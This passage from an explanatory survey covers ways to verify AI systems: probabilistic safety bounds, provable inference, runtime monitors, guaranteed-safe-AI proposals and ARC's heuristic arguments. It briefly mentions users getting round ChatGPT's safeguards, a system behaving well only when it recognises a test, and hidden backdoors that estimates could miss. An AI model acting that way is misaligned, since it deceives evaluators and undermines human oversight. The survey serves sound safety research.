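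Repeating a run with identical settings changed 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts, although Wadhwa and colleagues call the bounds deterministic. The software that served the model did not return exactly the same probabilities each time. The soundness proof treats these probabilities as fixed numbers, so a verdict close to the threshold deserves the same caution as a network property that barely holds over the real numbers.

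Some models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and BEAVER cannot explore every possible chain. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled 50 chains for each of 10 prompts and ran BEAVER on the answers alone. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the security test, but BEAVER certified the answer as risky for 80 of these. In the cases they inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the insecure line.

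### Bounds for very rare replies

A developer may care about replies that appear once in a million attempts, which BEAVER leaves among its open sequences. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for such replies directly and compute a lower bound on the probability that a model's reply to one prompt is harmful according to a chosen test.

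Their method explores the same kind of tree, but prioritizes sequences that seem likely to become harmful. It first records the model's internal values on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies and takes the difference between the two averages. An unfinished sequence scores highly if it is fairly probable and the model's internal values on it point in the direction of that difference. Whenever the test rejects a sequence, the method adds that sequence's probability to a running total.

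This total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because the rejected sequences do not overlap and unexplored ones could only add to it. If the search direction is a poor guide, the bound is small but still valid. The bound requires that a rejected beginning stay rejected however the reply continues.

For one dangerous request to Microsoft's model Phi-4, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful reply at all. When n random replies are all harmless, the standard upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is

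1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is about 0.26 for 12 replies, close to the figure that Nazeri and colleagues report. The probability of harm is thus certainly at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and probably no more than about 0.26, which is far too wide a range for deciding whether to release a model. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and another prompt, the lower bound reached 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, or about one reply in 750,000.

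Proving that the probability of a harmful reply is above zero is not very informative, because every reply has some chance of appearing. The size of the lower bound matters, as do the harmful replies the search finds, which developers can use in further training. A lower bound cannot prove a prompt safe, because the true probability may be higher.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity with Gemma-3-12B, their version certified 20 prompts as risky and BEAVER certified 47. The comparison favours BEAVER because the task was to find prompts that fail more than 10 per cent of the time, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer failures.

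### Proofs that follow an explanation of the network

Neither of these proofs depends on how a model arrives at its probabilities. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to use knowledge of that process in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it follows. A correct explanation should supply the reasoning that a trained network otherwise lacks, and so shorten a proof.

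Researchers trained very small transformers to find the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical, since lists of ten numbers would need more than 10¹⁸ runs.

The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. A proof based on this explanation has two parts. The first is a general argument, written once, that a certain calculation on a network's weights never overstates its accuracy. The second is that calculation, done for a particular network. The length of the proof is measured by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

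Suppose such a calculation compares the attention that pairs of numbers receive, and shows that the network is right unless the list contains a number exactly one below the largest. Of the 64⁴ lists, 63⁴ + 1 contain no such number, so the network's accuracy is at least about 93.9 per cent. The true accuracy may be 99.9 per cent, but this proof counts every list that does contain such a number as a possible error. Checking those lists separately would take a longer calculation but could give a tighter bound.

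Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds, but the bounds loosened less when the proof was based on a more faithful explanation of the network. A proof's length and the tightness of its bound can therefore measure how well someone understands a network.

The main obstacle is the small, irregular values left in a table of weights after subtracting the pattern that the explanation describes. A short proof has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the wrong direction at once. If five of these values can each shift a score by 0.1, the proof must allow for a shift of 0.5, although in practice they largely cancel out. These allowances add up from one part of the network to the next, which is likely to be a problem for networks with many layers.

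Wu, Jaburi and colleagues followed this up in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) with networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran about three times as fast as trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. In both projects, the theorem covers accuracy over a finite set of inputs whose right answers are exactly defined. A language model's task has no such definition, so even with a perfect explanation of its weights, researchers would still have to decide what to prove.

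### Translating a transformer into an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues want to turn a transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text one token at a time. Each step between states has a weight. The machine multiplies the weights along each path through the states and adds up the results to get its output. Researchers have long had algorithms for comparing and checking such machines, so a faithful translation would let them use those algorithms on language models.

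The translation first rewrites attention as a running calculation. Attention takes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. If two tokens have weights 1 and 3 and values 10 and 20, the average is (10 + 60)/4 = 17.5. A machine can compute this by storing the total weight and the current average, which are 1 and 10 after the first token and 4 and 17.5 after the second. The published formulas divide by the total weight again, which gives 4.375. Removing that last division corrects the error.

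The second step is to build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the output for the combined text. If r independent rows are enough to generate all the others, an automaton with r states can reproduce the table. If not, a smaller automaton can approximate it.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer, and the table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a text can begin with 22.5 billion different two-token sequences, and the table would have about 5 × 10²⁰ entries. They acknowledge that they have not been able to try the method on a real transformer, so for now it is a theoretical link between two fields.

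### Proving which model wrote a reply

People who use a language model over the internet cannot normally tell whether the provider has switched to a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model produced a reply. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare.

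The provider first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint c of one exact set of weights. For each request, it can then produce a proof of this statement:

some weights W have the fingerprint c, and the model with weights W produced the reply y to the prompt x

The proof is a zkSNARK, a short cryptographic proof that reveals nothing about W. Soundness has a slightly different meaning here, because a dishonest provider could get a false statement accepted, but only with negligible probability or an infeasible amount of computation.

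The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give these figures for one H100 graphics processor:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
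| Making the commitment | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, 17 for a single request |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17–21 seconds without a graphics processor |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

FlashProve can handle such a large model because its theorem concerns a single run. A network verifier has to cover every input in a range, but a provider using FlashProve has already run the model and only has to prove that it did the arithmetic correctly. The proof therefore doesn't cover the quality of the reply, and a provider can produce a valid proof for insecure code if the committed model wrote it.

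The team used Lean to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and keeps the weights secret. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. A faster C++ verifier gave the same answer on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs is not formally verified. A bug in it should not let a false proof past a correct verifier, but it could leak information about the weights.

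Proving every reply takes 72 times the usual GPU time, which is too expensive for most services. Proving one request in a hundred would add 72 per cent to the GPU time. FlashProve can produce proofs after the model has replied, so a client could ask for them at random, and a provider that often swapped models would risk getting caught.

Other researchers accept weaker guarantees to reduce the computation required. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check only a sample of the computation. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reuses methods that hide a user's prompt from the provider, and reports a check about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on one run of Llama-2-7B. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) kept the stronger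 guarantee and adapted a DeepSeek model to it a year before FlashProve.

A proof of this kind could make a BEAVER verdict more useful. The verdict holds for one set of weights, and a user cannot otherwise tell whether an online service runs them. If the evaluator publishes the fingerprint of the weights it tested, FlashProve can show that a reply came from those weights. Providers often round weights to save memory, so the evaluator would have to test the exact version in use. The FlashProve tests used a 4-bit version of Maverick, and a verdict about the full-precision model would not automatically apply to it.

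## Choosing whether to verify the model or what surrounds it

People can sometimes get the assurance they need about a system with a learned part without proving anything about that part itself. They can verify its outputs, verify ordinary software that limits what it can do, or rely on tests. Many projects will combine these options.

| Option | What the evidence covers | What it takes for granted | When it fits |
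|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a property of the model | Every input in a stated range | The property is the right one, and the running model computes the verified function | Small networks that read a few physical measurements |
| Let an unproved model write code and a proof | Everything the specification says about the code | The specification, the proof checker and the model of the machine | Jobs that ordinary software can do |
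| Put the model inside proved limits | The whole system, whatever the model outputs | The sensors, the backup and the description of the surroundings | Systems that always have a safe action available |
| Accept statistical evidence | The failure rate, at a stated level of confidence | Future use resembles the tests | Failures that are tolerable at a rate tests can measure |

A proof about the model applies to one set of weights, so every retraining requires a new proof. Such a proof can still be part of a larger argument, as in the system proofs that use Vehicle.

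Letting an unverified model write the code avoids this problem because the model is not part of the finished system. Nobody had to verify Claude before relying on the proofs that Anthropic reported for 123 libraries. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a related method in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automatic tool extracted the algorithm that a network had learned for adding numbers and wrote it in Python. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The method needs a compact algorithm to extract, and none is known for recognising cats.

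### Keeping a learned controller within proved limits

Consider again the network that drives a car behind another that keeps a constant speed. With a gap p, a closing speed v and a braking strength B that the car can always deliver, the car can still avoid a collision as long as

p > v²/(2B)

Ten times a second, the network proposes an acceleration. A short program called a runtime monitor works out the gap and the closing speed 0.1 seconds later and checks whether the inequality would still hold. If not, a backup controller ignores the network and brakes at B. With v = 20 metres per second and B = 5 metres per second squared, the monitor decides as follows:

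| Gap now | Network's proposal | Gap after 0.1 s | Gap needed then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | Speed up at 2 m/s² | 42.99 m | 40.80 m | The car follows the network |
| 42.5 m | Speed up at 2 m/s² | 40.49 m | 40.80 m | The backup brakes |
| 42.5 m | Slow down at 1 m/s² | 40.51 m | 39.60 m | The car follows the network |

The inequality is an invariant. If the car follows the network, the inequality holds after the step because the monitor has just checked it. If the backup controller brakes for time t, the gap and the gap needed both shrink by vt − Bt²/2, so the spare distance stays the same. In the middle row it is 2.5 metres before and after braking. While the car is closing in, the gap is smallest at the end of a step, so no collision can happen during the step.

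The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size and remains valid after retraining. The code to verify is a few lines of arithmetic. But the proof does depend on assumptions about the road. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the one ahead at 10. If the car ahead holds its speed, the safe gap is 40 metres. If it can brake as hard as the car behind, at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within 10 metres while the car behind needs 90, so the safe gap is 80 metres. Allowing for this braking makes the proof cover more real traffic, but the monitor will override the network more often.

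Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggest using two sets of assumptions for an autonomous vehicle. The main system has to follow a full set of driving rules in specified scenarios. Runtime monitors check whether the vehicle is still in one of those scenarios. If it isn't, a backup system takes over, which has fewer rules to satisfy and assumes less about the surroundings. The backup has to bring the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller while the car is moving would not be safe. This is harder for an aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air.

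The monitor also needs a measurement of the gap, and estimating it from camera images brings back the perception problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct object detection. That definition gives them something to prove, but the proof still depends on an assumption about the detector.

A limit of this kind can sometimes replace a proof about the network. In the vancomycin example, the drug's peak concentration is proportional to its dose. Ordinary code could calculate the largest safe dose each time and reduce any larger dose to that amount, which would keep the concentration within its limit for any network. A proof about the network would still be useful for showing that it never chooses a dose that has to be reduced. Checking a single output is not enough for a requirement such as local robustness,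 which depends on how the outputs for many inputs compare.

### What test results can support

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

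The result also applies only to similar conditions. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Engineers can get stronger results by combining parts that fail independently. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both should miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if heavy rain hides one obstacle in 10,000 from both, they will miss at least 100 times as many together.

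Tests are least reliable when somebody is looking for failures. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test. For large language models, though, most of the available evidence is still statistical. BEAVER computes sound bounds for one prompt, but it relies on ordinary statistics for any claim about a collection of prompts.

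### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests will not be enough for very capable AI systems. They want developers of such systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** defines which of those effects are acceptable.
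- A **verifier** produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the car example, the world model is the equations of motion plus the assumptions about the car ahead, and the specification is that the gap between the cars never reaches zero. A world model is necessary because a network verifier only checks how the network's outputs relate to its inputs, while harm depends on what happens as a result of those outputs. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on what happens when somebody follows it.

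The proposal covers a range of approaches, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Formal logic that relies on trained networks for some human concepts | Everything people might want, in every situation |
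| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for failures | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A sound upper limit on the probability of harm would count as a guarantee, and so would an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier does more computing. The world model can allow a set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for each behaviour in the set, just as the 80-metre gap is safe however hard the car ahead brakes, up to the assumed maximum.

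In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a more ambitious proposal for artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Under a global standard, powerful hardware would run only proof-carrying code. DNA synthesis machines and drones would act only after checking a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs generally wouldn't be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

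Tegmark and Omohundro argue that their plan would work against an AI of any intelligence because no AI can prove a false theorem, and checking a proof takes little computation. But a faulty checker can accept a false proof, as Lean's kernel did in July 2026. Checkers that have been proved correct, such as con-leche, reduce this risk. The plan also depends on proving the right theorem. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and learned provers have since made both much easier. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and most objections to their plan concern the specification and the world model.

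### Objections about the physical world

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) agrees that AI will help with proofs but doubts that it will soon solve the problem of modelling the world. Dickson's example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk in a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent.

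Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, one would have to simulate several years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

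Even a perfect model would need data about the body's initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so at that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that we cannot determine from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Dickson complains that they offer no way to get those facts, although the footnote suggests inferring them from observations and allowing for uncertainty.

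Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine they are using. A DNA synthesis machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, so its users would need thorough physical inspections as well as a proof. Dickson thought users of an online chatbot had no way to match a proof to the system they were using. FlashProve has since solved part of this problem by proving which weights produced a reply.

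### Replies to Dickson

One reader replied that Dickson had argued against a harder task than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, which requires no model of the human body. The reply is fair for that example, but the same paper also proposes an AI system to verify that the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit, and Tegmark and Omohundro want designs to be "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objection applies to both.

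Steve Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life, and that engineers have tested models based on them. Another commenter doubted that this helps much, because someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out the forms ice takes under pressure. In practice, scientists use different approximations for different problems and check them by experiment. This approach is often good enough for a car's brakes, but it gives no general method for predicting harm.

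Omohundro's more convincing reply is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. The car's monitor is a small example. An AI could also propose a design or an action with a proof that it meets a stated goal. A trusted checker could then accept or reject the proposal by checking the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI.

A third commenter accepted this for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on other systems. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to database servers across the internet, and one old version of the database has an unknown bug that a particular series of requests would trigger. Proving that the program can never cause damage would require describing every system it might reach, including bugs nobody has found. Harm to living things is even harder to describe. This objection seems right, and better provers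 would not remove it. Omohundro, answering a related question, said the main aim is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, which requires proofs about the infrastructure rather than the AI.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already given three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

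(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts ten times a second for an hour, n is 36,000. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is about 96.5 per cent, which is far too low for a car. The formula makes the uncertainty explicit and shows how accurate a model has to be. Justifying the value of ε will also usually take statistical evidence.

They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an AI needs to predict only what matters to its own plan and can correct mistakes on the way, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover side effects too. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is a good reason to write the model down even when the resulting guarantee is weak. The vancomycin proof, for instance, represents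 a patient's body by one volume and two rates, so a doctor can see at once how much it leaves out.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

In mid-2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple, to test these ideas. ARIA planned to build tools for writing world models and proofs, train AI to use them, and apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids. A powerful AI would act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked its outputs against a specification. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on applications by April 2025.

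ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025, it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were likely to gain the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

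*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, gives two reasons for the change: the speed of AI progress and the lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The original plan also relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers disproved.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help to prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. In an earlier project, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and identified promising uses for AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of the theory projects as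 closed and others as active, including one on a logic for verified machine learning led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey.

None of this work has yet produced a learned controller that runs in the physical world under a proved guarantee. ARIA changed course for reasons other than a failure of the modelling, so the change is not evidence that Dickson was right. But the programme has moved towards software, where specifications are easiest to write, and has postponed the applications that would have tested his objections. Ammann still hopes to certify systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup.

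### Heuristic arguments where proof is out of reach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is working on heuristic arguments as a substitute for proofs about the model itself. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behavior from its weights, treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. The estimate can be wrong, so the method isn't sound as a proof is, but it avoids the worst-case allowances that make proofs about networks so loose. For example, 100 shifts of 0.1 with independent signs typically total about 1, compared with 10 in the worst case.

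In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer of ARC uses a problem about whole numbers to show how a heuristic argument differs from sampling. Each number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and 520 score +1 while 480 score −1, the sampling estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04, on the assumption that the rest are similar. A heuristic argument treats the unchecked scores as cancelling out, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is almost zero.

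If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 in size, so the heuristic estimate is far closer. Winer notes that the presumption behind this estimate would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. ARC expects that when such a presumption is false, there will be a reason, which researchers can then add to the argument.

For a network, the calculation works layer by layer. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 100 independent inputs by 0.1 and adds the results. If each input has mean 0 and variance 1, so does the sum. If the sum is also normally distributed, its mean after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, which can be calculated without running the network. Later layers need further statistics, because units that share inputs are not independent and the output of a ReLU is not normally distributed.

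The method could be most useful for rare failures. Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed score is more than six standard deviations above its average. This happens about once in a billion runs, so a million tests would probably find nothing, but the calculation gives the rate directly. However, the calculation could miss a failure that training produced and the simple distribution does not describe, such as a hidden backdoor.

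ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, some calculation of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. By 2026, ARC had an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple multilayer networks more efficiently than sampling. It has also found methods for some other random systems and launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

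These results do not yet apply to a useful trained model. Training creates structure that random weights lack, and a good estimate must account for it. Winer says ARC does not fully understand even one nontrivial problem of this type. ARC has also spent little time on real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. Because someone could scramble a finished network to hide how it works, ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training. An outside evaluator who has only the finished weights might therefore be unable to use the method.

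In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. The plan requires that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, which the director thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which the director thinks is less likely than not. If the plan is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.
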